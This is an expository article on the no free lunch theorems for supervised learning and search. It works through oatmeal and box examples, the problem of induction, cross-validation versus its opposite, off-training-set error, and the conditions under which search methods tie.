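# The no free lunch theorems and the definition of general capability

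## Tasks, learners and the problem of generalising

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning and search, most of them from the 1990s. They concern methods that take in some observations and then have to handle cases outside them, such as a spam filter, a statistical model or a program that looks for the cheapest delivery route. The theorems show that if every mathematically possible task counts equally, any two such methods perform equally well on average by the usual measures of success. A method that does better than another on some tasks must therefore do worse on others. Calling a system better on average, or "generally capable", has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count and how much.

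Much of the strangeness goes away once the words have exact meanings, and a small example is enough to fix them.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty before eating it. The prediction is based on three features: whether the bowl is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. Three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. If these features fully determine the taste, the truth about which bowls are tasty is a labelling, meaning a list of eight verdicts, one for each kind of bowl.

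A *task* is a problem with a definite measure of success. Here the task is to learn one labelling, and the measure is the share of untasted bowls predicted correctly. Other tasks include finding the highest point of a function or acting in an environment. The *task space* is the set of all mathematically possible tasks of a given form, sensible or not. For the oatmeal it has 2^8 = 256 members. One of them is "tasty exactly when hot", which is a plausible guess, but a great many others follow no simple pattern.

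The number of possible labellings grows very quickly as features are added. With n yes/no features there are 2^n kinds of bowl and 2^(2^n) labellings, so three features give 256 labellings, four give 65,536 and five give about 4.3 billion. Ten features give 1,024 kinds of bowl and roughly 10^308 labellings, while physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. Even someone who had tried 1,000 of the 1,024 kinds would have 24 left to try, and 2^24 labellings, nearly 17 million, would fit everything they had tasted.

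A *learner* is any rule that takes data and returns predictions for cases not in the data. The "any" is literal. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress, a rule that extends the past pattern is a learner, but so is a rule that reverses it, and so is a rule that predicts "tasty" no matter what the data were. Suppose the person has tried the six kinds of bowl that are cold or dull (or both) and disliked every one. The two kinds left are both hot and bright, and differ only in smell. Of the 256 labellings, four survive:

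| Kind of bowl | Labelling 1 | Labelling 2 | Labelling 3 | Labelling 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six kinds already tasted | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Hot, bright, no smell | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, reeking | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

A learner that extends the pattern predicts that the two remaining bowls are also bad, and gets both right if labelling 1 is true. A contrarian learner predicts that both are good, and gets both right if labelling 4 is true. Both rules are consistent with all six tastings, and each remaining bowl is tasty in two of the four labellings.

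The number of possible learners is enormous. Six tastings can turn out in 2^6 = 64 ways, and a learner gives one of four answers for each, so this choice of six bowls alone allows 4^64 different learners, about 3 × 10^38. Nearly all of them are senseless, but the theorems apply to them as well as to the few that people use. Many of those few need a model from the user in addition to data. A model is a restricted set of candidate labellings or formulas from which the program picks the best fit. Once the user has chosen the model, the program and model together form a rule from data to predictions, and so are a learner.

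In a search problem, the eater instead gives each kind of bowl a score from 0 to 10 and wants to find the best one in as few tastings as possible. A *search method* is any rule that chooses which point of a function to evaluate next, given the values seen so far. This is essentially the definition in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert 2020), a retrospective by David Wolpert, who proved many of the theorems. He counts only new evaluations, so a method that proposes a bowl already tasted has to choose again. With eleven possible scores for each of the eight bowls, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, search tasks. Unlike a learner, which has to make predictions from whatever data it receives, a search method selects its own data and doesn't need to predict anything, as long as it reaches a good bowl early.

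The last concept needed is the *task weighting*, the probability or importance given to each task when averaging performance over many tasks. The uniform average gives each of the 256 labellings a weight of 1/256. A person convinced that taste depends on at most one feature would instead divide all the weight among eight labellings: always tasty, never tasty, tasty when hot, tasty when cold, and the four equivalents for colour and smell. That person needs to try only three bowls, one that is hot but dull and odourless, one that is bright but cold and odourless, and one that reeks but is cold and dull. Each of the eight labellings gives a different pattern of results on those three bowls, so the results settle whether the other five kinds are tasty. All the extra information comes from the weighting, since the oatmeal itself hasn't changed.

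People usually have a weighting without writing it down. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Someone who runs the same program on every instance behaves as if they knew only that the task was a travelling salesman problem, not which one. Wolpert guesses that researchers have put tens of thousands of person-years into such programs, and the resulting methods presumably suit the instances researchers care about.

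### Why data leave the next case open

The four surviving labellings are a very small version of an old philosophical problem. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and more briefly in a book of 1748, David Hume asked what justifies inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish because earlier loaves did. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument against that principle as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot prove the principle, because it establishes only what nobody can conceive to be false, and in Hume's words "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that the principle will hold since it has held so far already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Philosophers have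 offered many replies. On the encyclopedia's reading, the no free lunch theorems restate the first half of the dilemma, because every learner does badly in some possible situations and so logic alone cannot guarantee that it will do well.

Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty in 1954. Even if past patterns continue, we still have to say which patterns. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue, but the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions about the first emerald observed after that date. The oatmeal example raises the same problem without a contrived word, because the six bad bowls fit "oatmeal is never tasty" and "oatmeal is tasty exactly when hot and bright" equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take Goodman's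 riddle to be about describing induction, whereas Hume's problem is about justifying it. The theorems do not require an answer to the riddle, since they hold for every rule of extrapolation, including rules that extrapolate "grue" instead of "green".

So something other than the data has to make a learner prefer one extrapolation to another that fits equally well. This is called *inductive bias*. The term is not a criticism, since a learner with no bias would have no grounds for any prediction about the two hot, bright bowls.

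It is hard to say what makes one bias better than another, even when the right answer seems obvious. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. In three observations, it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Almost anyone would guess that it returns every input unchanged, and so maps 0 to 0. But 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible values at 0. One of them is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the formula fits the observations, but it maps 0 to 9.

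Standard learning theory favours small families of formulas, but this does not determine which small family to choose, so it does not by itself justify the obvious guess over its rival. Large families are a problem because they can nearly always supply a formula that fits the accidents of a small sample and then fails on new cases. The obvious guess might be defended on the grounds that it is one of only 361 straight lines in this arithmetic, while the rival is one of 130,321 formulas of degree three or lower. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rival also belongs to a family of 361 formulas, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² and vary only in their last two terms. This family seems contrived because nobody would have picked it without first seeing the rival, but that judgement is itself an inductive bias. If the true function is the rival, the contrived family does well and the straight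 lines do badly.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model of natural selection to argue that experience alone cannot supply the bias, even though straight lines have served people well in the past and evolution has had billions of years to tune the brains that find them natural. In the model, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond correctly to those three. But if the original population was a uniform sample of all possible functions, only one in nineteen survives a new number on day four, which is no better than chance, because the creatures are still spread evenly over every possible response to it.

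This is Hume's circle again, with evolution in place of argument from experience. Learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, so it needs a bias of its own. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that real life did not begin from a uniform population, since simple molecular machinery computes some functions far more often than others. That gave evolution a bias to work with, but the bias existed before the first round of selection. The model shows that experience can help in choosing a learner by refining a bias, but cannot create the first one.

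### How the results came about

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible way of sorting objects into classes counts equally, any two distinct objects are exactly as similar as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling. (Any two of the eight kinds of bowl get the same label in 128 of the 256 labellings, however alike they seem.) The first no free lunch theorems were about learning. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992), Wolpert argued that reasoning without assumptions about the world cannot justify any link between how well a learner fits its data and how well it predicts elsewhere. Schaffer, in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), stated that good performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between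 Learning Algorithms* (1996) was the fullest early treatment and used the phrase "no free lunch", which he credited to the computer scientist David Haussler. Wolpert and Macready had already extended the idea to search in a 1995 technical report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*. Their later article, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), became the standard reference, with more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020.

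Strauss and Balasubramanian's *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the 1997 article, calls the theorems "absolutely infuriating", because showing that a new search method outperforms others on some set of test problems also shows that it does worse than them, on average, on all the problems outside the set. The inference is correct if every function outside the set counts equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern at all, but hardly anyone who publishes a search method means to recommend it for functions without a pattern.

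## The theorem for learning from examples

The theorem for learning can be proved by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald start with a person who eats one bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and, using only the earlier bowls, predicts whether each will be tasty. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. A learner is a rule that gives one prediction for the first morning, one for each of the two possible records on the second, and one for each of the four on the third. That makes seven yes/no choices, so there are 2^7 = 128 learners.

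The table compares two of them, with T for tasty and N for not tasty. Both predict "tasty" on the first morning. After that, one predicts that each bowl will be like the one before, and the other predicts that it will be different.

| History | Mistakes when predicting "same as yesterday" | Mistakes when predicting "different from yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
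| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, as would the column for any of the other 126 learners. This is because, for any given learner, exactly one history produces each sequence of right and wrong predictions. For example, the learner is right, wrong and then right only if the first bowl matches its prediction, the second is the opposite of its next prediction, and the third matches again. The eight histories therefore match the eight possible sequences one to one. Every learner has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, which averages to 1/2, the same as guessing.

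Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this also holds for learners that assign probabilities, if the error is the probability assigned to the wrong outcome. The average error is still 1/2, but a cautious learner does very well or very badly on fewer histories. A learner that always assigns 50% has an error of 1/2 in all eight histories.

### From eight bowls to the general theorem

With eight kinds of bowl, six tastings leave four possible labellings of the remaining two. Any pair of predictions for those two is right about both in one labelling, right about only one in two labellings, and wrong about both in the last, so the average error is 1/2. This is true whatever the results of the six tastings, so the average over all 256 labellings is also 1/2.

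For the general case, take any finite set of inputs with two possible labels, any learner, and any training set that leaves out at least one input. Let x be a missing input, and sort all labellings into pairs that agree everywhere except at x. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction at x for both and is wrong for exactly one. Its average error at x is therefore 1/2. The same is true of every other missing input, which proves the simplest form of the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem: *averaged uniformly over all labellings, every learner has an off-training-set error of 1/2*. With k possible labels, the same argument gives 1 − 1/k.

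Wolpert and Schaffer also allowed for noise, so that the same kind of bowl can be tasty one day and not another. A task then gives each kind a probability of being tasty, and the uniform average treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, independently for each kind. The expected error on unseen kinds is again 1/2, however common or rare each kind is.

The theorem needs all of its conditions. It measures *off-training-set error*, the error rate counted only on cases that did not occur in the training data. If the tasted bowls counted too, remembering them would help. After six tastings, a learner that remembers the six verdicts and guesses the other two would average an error of 1/8 over all eight kinds, while one that reports the reverse of every remembered verdict would average 7/8. The theorem also assumes *zero-one loss*, meaning that every wrong prediction counts as 1 and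 every right one as 0. Finally, it assumes a uniform average, and whether that is reasonable is a separate question.

The theorem also requires that the choice of training cases not depend on the labels of the cases left out, a condition Baxter (1999) spells out in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*. If a cook served six kinds of bowl and kept the two best for himself, a kind's absence would be evidence that it was tasty.

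Learners can differ in expected error when the labellings are not weighted equally. Wolpert gives a formula that works for any weighting but does not specify which one to use. The expected error depends on how well the learner's predictions are "aligned" with the probabilities of the labellings that still fit the data. Suppose all six observed bowls were bad, and "all eight are bad" now has a probability of 0.7, while the other three surviving labellings have 0.1 each. A learner that predicts two more bad bowls has an expected error of 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. A learner that predicts two good bowls has an expected error of 0.8.

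According to the blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), many in machine learning cite the theorem to support the weaker claim that no single model is best at everything, when its content is closer to "You can't learn from data without making assumptions". The weaker claim is true and follows from the theorem. But someone who cites the theorem as a reason to try several models and keep whichever tests best has misunderstood it, because the theorem applies to that procedure too.

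### Cross-validation and its opposite

The standard procedure for choosing among learners is *cross-validation*. A researcher hides part of the data, trains every candidate on the rest, and scores the candidates on the hidden part. The researcher repeats this with other parts hidden, then picks the candidate with the best score and trains it on all the data. *Anti-cross-validation* is the same except that the researcher picks the candidate with the worst score. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same fixed list of candidates. One uses cross-validation and the other uses anti-cross-validation. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learner, so the theorem implies that the two scientists have the same average error on unseen cases.

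It is fairly easy to produce an oatmeal task on which the second scientist wins, although Wolpert remarks that such tasks are difficult to produce. Suppose there are two candidate rules, and both ignore the features of the bowls. The majority rule predicts that every untasted bowl will get whichever verdict was more common among the tasted ones, and tosses a coin if the verdicts are tied. The minority rule always predicts the opposite. Each scientist tastes six of the eight kinds, hides them one at a time to score the two rules, and then predicts the remaining two. The table gives the error on those two, averaged over the 28 possible choices of six.

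| Tasty kinds among the eight | Number of labellings | Error with cross-validation | Error with anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| 4 | 70 | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| All labellings | 256 | 50% | 50% |

Anti-cross-validation wins when good and bad kinds are nearly balanced, even on a task as orderly as "tasty exactly when hot". If four kinds are good and four are bad, and the sample has four bad bowls and two good ones, the remaining kinds are all good, so predicting the majority label is a mistake. If the list of candidates included a learner that looks for a single decisive feature, cross-validation would win on "tasty exactly when hot", but it would have to do worse on other labellings, because no list can change the bottom row.

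The table also shows why Wolpert puts quotation marks around "as many" when he writes that each procedure wins on as many tasks as the other. Anti-cross-validation wins on 182 labellings and cross-validation on only 74. The two procedures are equal only when each win is weighted by its size, because cross-validation's wins are larger on average. Cross-validation's worst error in any row is 71.4%, compared with 100% for anti-cross-validation. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert observed that cross-validation may do better in this kind of worst-case comparison, even under zero-one loss. He still speculates that such asymmetries might justify using it, though nobody has worked out how.

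Hardly any scientist would seriously consider anti-cross-validation. Wolpert takes this as evidence of a shared assumption about which tasks occur, and says nobody has managed to formalise it. Researchers argue about nearly every other inductive bias, such as preferences for smooth functions or short programs, but not about this one. The assumption also justifies contests that rank learners on hidden test data, since a good score on those data is a reason to expect good predictions on further cases only if the assumption holds.

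### Losses other than right and wrong

The claim that all learners are equal is false for many ways of scoring predictions. Wolpert describes the first paper as covering the senses in which there are no distinctions between learners before any assumptions are made. *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), a companion paper in the same journal, covers the senses in which such distinctions exist.

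Squared error is the usual example. Suppose each kind of bowl has a whole-number score from 0 to 10, every score is equally likely, and the loss is the square of the prediction's distance from the true score. A learner that always predicts 5 has an average loss of 10, while one that always predicts 10 has an average loss of 35. The first is better, with no assumption beyond the uniform average, because 5 is never more than 5 away from the true score. Under zero-one loss the two would tie, since each is right one time in eleven.

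This free lunch involves no learning, though, since neither learner used any data. In the working paper, Wolpert proved that even under losses like squared error, every learner does as well on average as its "randomized" version, which is roughly a learner that makes the same guesses equally often but ignores the data. Under the uniform average, then, using the examples never improves average performance, although knowing the scale on which the answers lie can.

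### A second theorem with the same name

A 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David contains a different no free lunch theorem, which concerns the worst case instead of the average. If there are two labels and the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a task on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though another learner makes no mistakes on that task. Error here has its ordinary meaning, so training cases count if they reappear in the test. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the proof so that a computer can check it.

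The proof reuses the pairing argument. With n training examples, pick 2n inputs and draw both training and test cases from them uniformly at random. The examples cover at most n of the inputs, so at least half remain unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's error on the unseen inputs is 1/2, so its overall error averages at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Some labelling must give an error at least as high as this average, and that labelling is the task on which the learner fails.

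The last step turns an expected error of 1/4 into the figures in the theorem. Let p be the probability that the learner's error on this task is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p has to be at least 1/7.

These numbers are weak because the theorem allows the learner to see nearly half of the inputs. If the examples make up at most a tenth of the inputs, at least nine tenths are unseen, and the same argument gives an expected error of at least 0.45 on the worst task.

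The proof uses the uniform average only to show that a bad task exists, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks almost all labellings are irrelevant must still accept the second theorem, but can reply that the bad task is probably one of the irrelevant ones. The theorem doesn't establish how many bad tasks there are or whether anyone will ever encounter one. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia point out that basically the same proof strategy gives Wolpert's result if you count only errors on unseen cases.

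The requirement that another learner succeed is easy to meet, because a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the correct labelling of this one task meets it. The requirement still matters because it excludes tasks that are impossible for every learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no learner that takes only data as input performs well on every task on which some such learner performs well.

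That is a much weaker claim than saying that all learners are equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, where for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more. In that setting, some learners are better than others, but none is best. The second theorem is therefore enough to argue that no learner can do everything. Arguing that no learner is better than any other requires the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem, with its uniform average and its restriction to unseen cases.

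### The dispute over off-training-set error

Most of learning theory uses what Roos and others call i.i.d. error, or standard error. Each test case is a fresh draw from the same source as the training examples, so it may repeat one of them. Wolpert leaves repeats out because reproducing the training labels is a different ability from generalising. He compares this to searching, where a method should get no credit for revisiting a good point it has already found. If the learner is a scientist and the inputs are possible experiments, off-training-set error measures how well the scientist's theory predicts experiments that nobody has done yet.

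Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less convinced when there is noise, because a kind of bowl that was tasty once may be tasty only 60% of the time. The person can therefore still learn more about kinds they have already tried.

Baxter objects that the theorem applies only when test cases can never coincide with training cases. In an average over all possible training sets, the source of the test cases must therefore change with each training set, as though an adversary chose it after seeing the data. If the source of the test cases is fixed, the theorem's conditions imply that it shares no inputs with the source of the training cases. Baxter compares this to training a neural network on pictures of handwritten characters and then testing it on faces. He adds that a huge input space does not satisfy the condition either, because overlap is still possible even if it almost never happens.

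Baxter is right about the formal condition, but it makes little difference to the pessimistic conclusion. The pairing argument works for one training set at a time and needs no adversary. The two kinds of error can differ by at most the probability that a new case is one the learner has already seen, so they are nearly the same when overlap is rare. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of 40 yes/no features with all combinations equally likely and up to a million training examples, for which this probability is at most about one in a million. Under the uniform average, allowing overlap helps a learner only on the test cases it can answer from memory, so a learner that had memorised all million examples would still have a standard error above 49.9999%.

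In real data some cases are much more common than others, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) address this by counting duplicates in the training set. A large sample with few duplicates is evidence that most of the probability lies on unseen cases, because the sample would contain many duplicates if the seen cases made up a large share of what the source produces. They use the number of duplicates to derive an upper limit on the gap between standard and off-training-set error. The limit holds with 95% confidence for every possible set of predictions at once, whatever the source.

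They calculated this limit for 17 data sets from a public collection that machine learning researchers often use:

| Data set | Training examples | Repeats | Limit on the gap between the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 3.8 points |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 9.6 points |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 35 points |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 65 points |
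| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 100 points |

The limit was below 20 percentage points for 11 of the 17 and above 50 for four, where it is close to useless. Roos and colleagues conclude that both sides had overstated their case. When duplicates are few, any guarantee about standard error also applies to off-training-set error, with only a modest loss, so Wolpert went too far in calling the tools of conventional learning theory "ill-suited" to it. Defenders of conventional theory went too far in dismissing off-training-set error as irrelevant when features are continuous. They reasoned that exact repeats should then never occur, but people round and truncate their measurements, so repeats do occur and the two errors can differ.

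This sharpens the conflict with learning theory, whose guarantees distinguish cross-validation from its opposite. In a simple version of cross-validation, a researcher trains k candidates on half of n examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, for any source of independent examples, the expected standard error of this choice exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln k / n). With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 2 percentage points. By the same argument, choosing the candidate with the most errors gives a result close to the worst candidate. If the two kinds of error nearly coincide, it seems impossible for both procedures to have the same average error.

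This is because under the uniform average, the best and worst candidates both have errors very close to 50%, so it hardly matters which one the researcher picks. In large problems with few repeats, anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation only on tasks where all the candidates are nearly useless, and only by a tiny margin. Anti-cross-validation won by wide margins in the oatmeal table because six examples are too few to make the guarantee meaningful, and because they cover three quarters of the inputs. On any large task where the candidates differ substantially, cross-validation wins. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this justifies cross-validation, relative to whatever candidates the researcher supplies, and they call it an "aberration" to say that the opposite procedure is equally justified.

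Wolpert accepts the guarantees but argues that they don't justify the conclusion "my learner made few errors on a large training set, and it chose from a small family of formulas, so it will probably make few errors on unseen cases". Suppose that coin tosses decided all the labels, and that a researcher tests 100 fixed formulas on 1,000 examples. The chance that any formula gets 60% or more right is less than one in a million, so the researcher is very unlikely to be misled. But if one did, it would still get only about half of the unseen cases right. A researcher who sees a score of 60% needs to know whether it is a fluke or the sign of a real pattern, and that depends on how probable patterned tasks were to begin with.

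The guarantees hold the task fixed and average over the data sets that might have turned up. Wolpert considers this backwards, since the researcher knows the data but not the task. He recognises that this is an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that his approach needs a probability for every task, and they see no reason to believe such probabilities exist in the world.

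## The theorem for search and optimisation

Search also has a no free lunch theorem, which is in one respect stronger than the theorem for learning. Under the uniform average, search methods tie on every score that depends only on the values they have found, whereas learners tie only for some ways of scoring predictions, such as counting errors.

### Three boxes

Wolpert and Macready model a search task as a function f from a finite set X of points to a finite set Y of values. Finite sets are enough for anything that runs on a computer, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 32 or 64. Their definition of a search method requires that it never evaluate the same point twice. The definition covers most general-purpose methods, including evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine the good points found so far, but not methods such as branch and bound, which rely on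 evaluating partial solutions.

The model measures search effort in evaluations, not time. Two methods can therefore tie even if one picks its next point in a microsecond and the other needs an hour of calculation. If a program checks all the neighbours of its current point before moving to the best one, each neighbour it checks counts as an evaluation.

A very small example has three boxes, A, B and C. Each either contains a coin (value 1) or is empty (value 0), and the aim is to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. There are 2^3 = 8 possible functions from boxes to values. The table shows how many boxes a searcher has to open when following each of two different orders.

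| Boxes with a coin | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| A only | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 2 | 3 |
| C only | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a coin in the first box opened on four functions, in the second on two, in the third on one, and find no coin on the remaining one. The other four orders give the same counts. Adapting the order to what the boxes contain does not help here, because every box opened before the search succeeds is empty.

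The general statement is Wolpert and Macready's Theorem 1. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₂).

Here m is the number of evaluations, and d_m^y is a list of m values in the order they are found. P(d_m^y | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces that list on function f. For a method without randomness this is 0 or 1, so each sum counts the functions on which the method produces the list. For example, when m = 2, the order A, B, C produces the list "empty, coin" on two functions (a coin in B only, and coins in B and C). The order C, A, B also produces it on two (a coin in A only, and coins in A and B).

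Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m, but a direct count also works. The method's first point is fixed, so the first value on the list gives the value of f at that point. That value determines the second point, the second value gives the value of f there, and so on. After m steps, the list has fixed f at exactly m points and left it free at the others, so |Y|^(|X|−m) functions produce the list for any method. The proof extends to methods that make random choices.

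It follows that, on average over all functions, a method that always climbs towards higher values finds high values no faster than one that always descends, and every method does as well as opening boxes at random. Random choice isn't always bad. In the version of the oatmeal problem with scores from 0 to 10, the chance of finding a 10 within m tastings is 1 − (10/11)^m, or about 38% after five. Wolpert and Macready suggest averages of this kind as a minimum standard. If a method's best value improves no faster than this on a real task, there is little reason to think the method suits that task.

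A second theorem covers functions that change during the search. Methods again perform equally well, apart from the first evaluation, when their performance is averaged over every reversible way the function could change.

Wolpert and Macready also fix one function and average over methods. Suppose two methods have each run for a while on the same function, and the user has to choose which one to continue. Averaged over all pairs of methods that could have produced the results so far, continuing the one that has found the worse value does just as well as continuing the one that has found the better value, whatever the function is. This resembles the tie between cross-validation and anti-cross-validation, except that no assumption about which tasks occur can break it. The user also needs an assumption about the methods, which is easy to accept because nearly all the methods in this average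 are rules that nobody would write down.

### Performance as a match between method and weighting

As with learners, an unequal weighting allows search methods to differ. Write P(f) for the task weighting. The probability that method a produces a given list is then

P(d_m^y | m, a) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a) P(f).

Wolpert and Macready point out that this sum is an inner product, the operation that multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list is the method's profile, which gives the probability of the desired result on each function, and the other is the task weighting. The inner product is large when the method succeeds on the functions with the most weight.

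Suppose success means finding a coin in the first box opened. A method that opens A first has a profile of 1 on the four functions with a coin in A and 0 on the other four. Let the weighting be 0.4 for "A only", 0.2 for "A and B", 0.1 each for "B only" and "C only", and 0.05 for each of the remaining four. Opening A first succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.7. The probability is 0.4 for opening B first and 0.25 for opening C first.

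Geometrically, each list is an arrow in a space with one dimension per function, here eight. The uniform weighting points along the diagonal, where all eight coordinates are equal. Every profile for success at the first box has four 1s and four 0s, so it makes an angle of 45° with the diagonal. The profiles therefore lie on a cone around the uniform weighting, all equally close to it. A weighting that leans away from the diagonal is closer to some profiles than to others, and the methods with the closest profiles do best.

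"Real problems have structure" is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer any particular method. Someone who knows that coins are usually in one favourite box, but not which box, still doesn't know where to look first. Wolpert and Macready show this formally by averaging over all possible weightings of the functions instead of over the functions themselves, and the methods tie again. A researcher has to know the structure and choose a method that reflects it. Wolpert and Macready admit that this is hard to do explicitly. Even for the travelling salesman problem, it is difficult to write down a plausible P(f) or to derive the best method from one.

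### Which sets of functions produce a tie

A small change to the set of functions can break the tie. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all search methods tie on a set of equally weighted functions exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values of any member among the points always gives a member of the set. The set {A only, B only, C only} is closed, and every order finds the coin once in the first box opened, once in the second and once in the third. The set {A only, B only} is not closed, because moving the coin to C gives a function outside it. The order A, B, C then needs 1.5 boxes on average, while C, A, B needs 2.5.

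The reason becomes clear when functions are grouped into families, each containing every arrangement of the same values. If a method evaluates every point, the resulting list of values identifies the function, because the method and the list together determine which value came from which point. A method therefore produces each possible ordering of a family's values on exactly one member of the family. All methods thus perform equally well over a whole family, and so over any collection of whole families. These collections are the closed sets. If a set contains one member of a family but lacks another, some method produces a certain list on the member that is present, and another method produces the same list only on the missing member. A score that rewards only that list ranks the first method above the second on this set.

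In *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, Igel and Toussaint (2003) used the families to count the closed sets. With three boxes there are four families, for zero, one, two or three coins. A closed set contains either all of a family or none of it, so there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets.

| Points, each with value 0 or 1 | Families | Non-empty closed sets | All non-empty sets |
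|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 8 (the kinds of oatmeal) | 9 | 511 | about 10^77 |

For any finite X and Y, the number of families is the binomial coefficient (|X| + |Y| − 1 choose |X|). The share of sets that are closed under permutation falls towards zero extremely fast as X grows.

Igel and Toussaint's count doesn't prove that the theorem almost never applies in practice, because it assumes a set picked uniformly from all possible sets of functions. A uniform average over sets is no more realistic than a uniform average over functions. The sets that people care about are not a random sample, and some of them are closed under permutation. For example, a random four-digit PIN corresponds to one of 10,000 functions, each equal to 1 at the correct PIN and 0 elsewhere, and every order of guessing takes 5,000.5 attempts on average.

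Igel and Toussaint recognise the gap and offer another argument, based on neighbouring points. Two kinds of oatmeal are neighbours if they differ in one feature. If scores never differ by more than 4 between neighbours for any function in the set, but some function in the set includes both a 0 and a 10, then shuffling that function's values can put the 0 next to the 10. The shuffled function breaks the limit, so the set is not closed. A similar argument works if every function in the set has fewer local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) than some arrangement of its values would produce. This approach is much more convincing than the count because it relies on a property that someone can check in a particular application.

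Even so, a set that isn't closed guarantees only that some methods differ on some score, which Igel and Toussaint call the possibility of a "free appetizer". The difference can be small. If we remove one labelling from the 256 in the oatmeal example, such as the one in which only hot, bright, odourless bowls are tasty, the remaining 255 are not closed. A person who starts with a hot, bright, odourless bowl finds a tasty one at the first attempt on 127 of them (49.8%), and a person who starts with any other kind does so on 128 (50.2%).

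*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) compared all 24 orders of evaluating four points. On the complete set of 16 functions with values 0 and 1, the results agreed with the theorem. Sroka then built two new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same functions, and on these the orders separated into stable rankings. By the theorem, that can happen only if a benchmark lacks some shuffles of its members or includes some more often than others. The experiment provides little evidence about practical methods because the orders were fixed in advance, regardless of the values found. It shows, however, how a benchmark's designer can unintentionally favour some orders over others.

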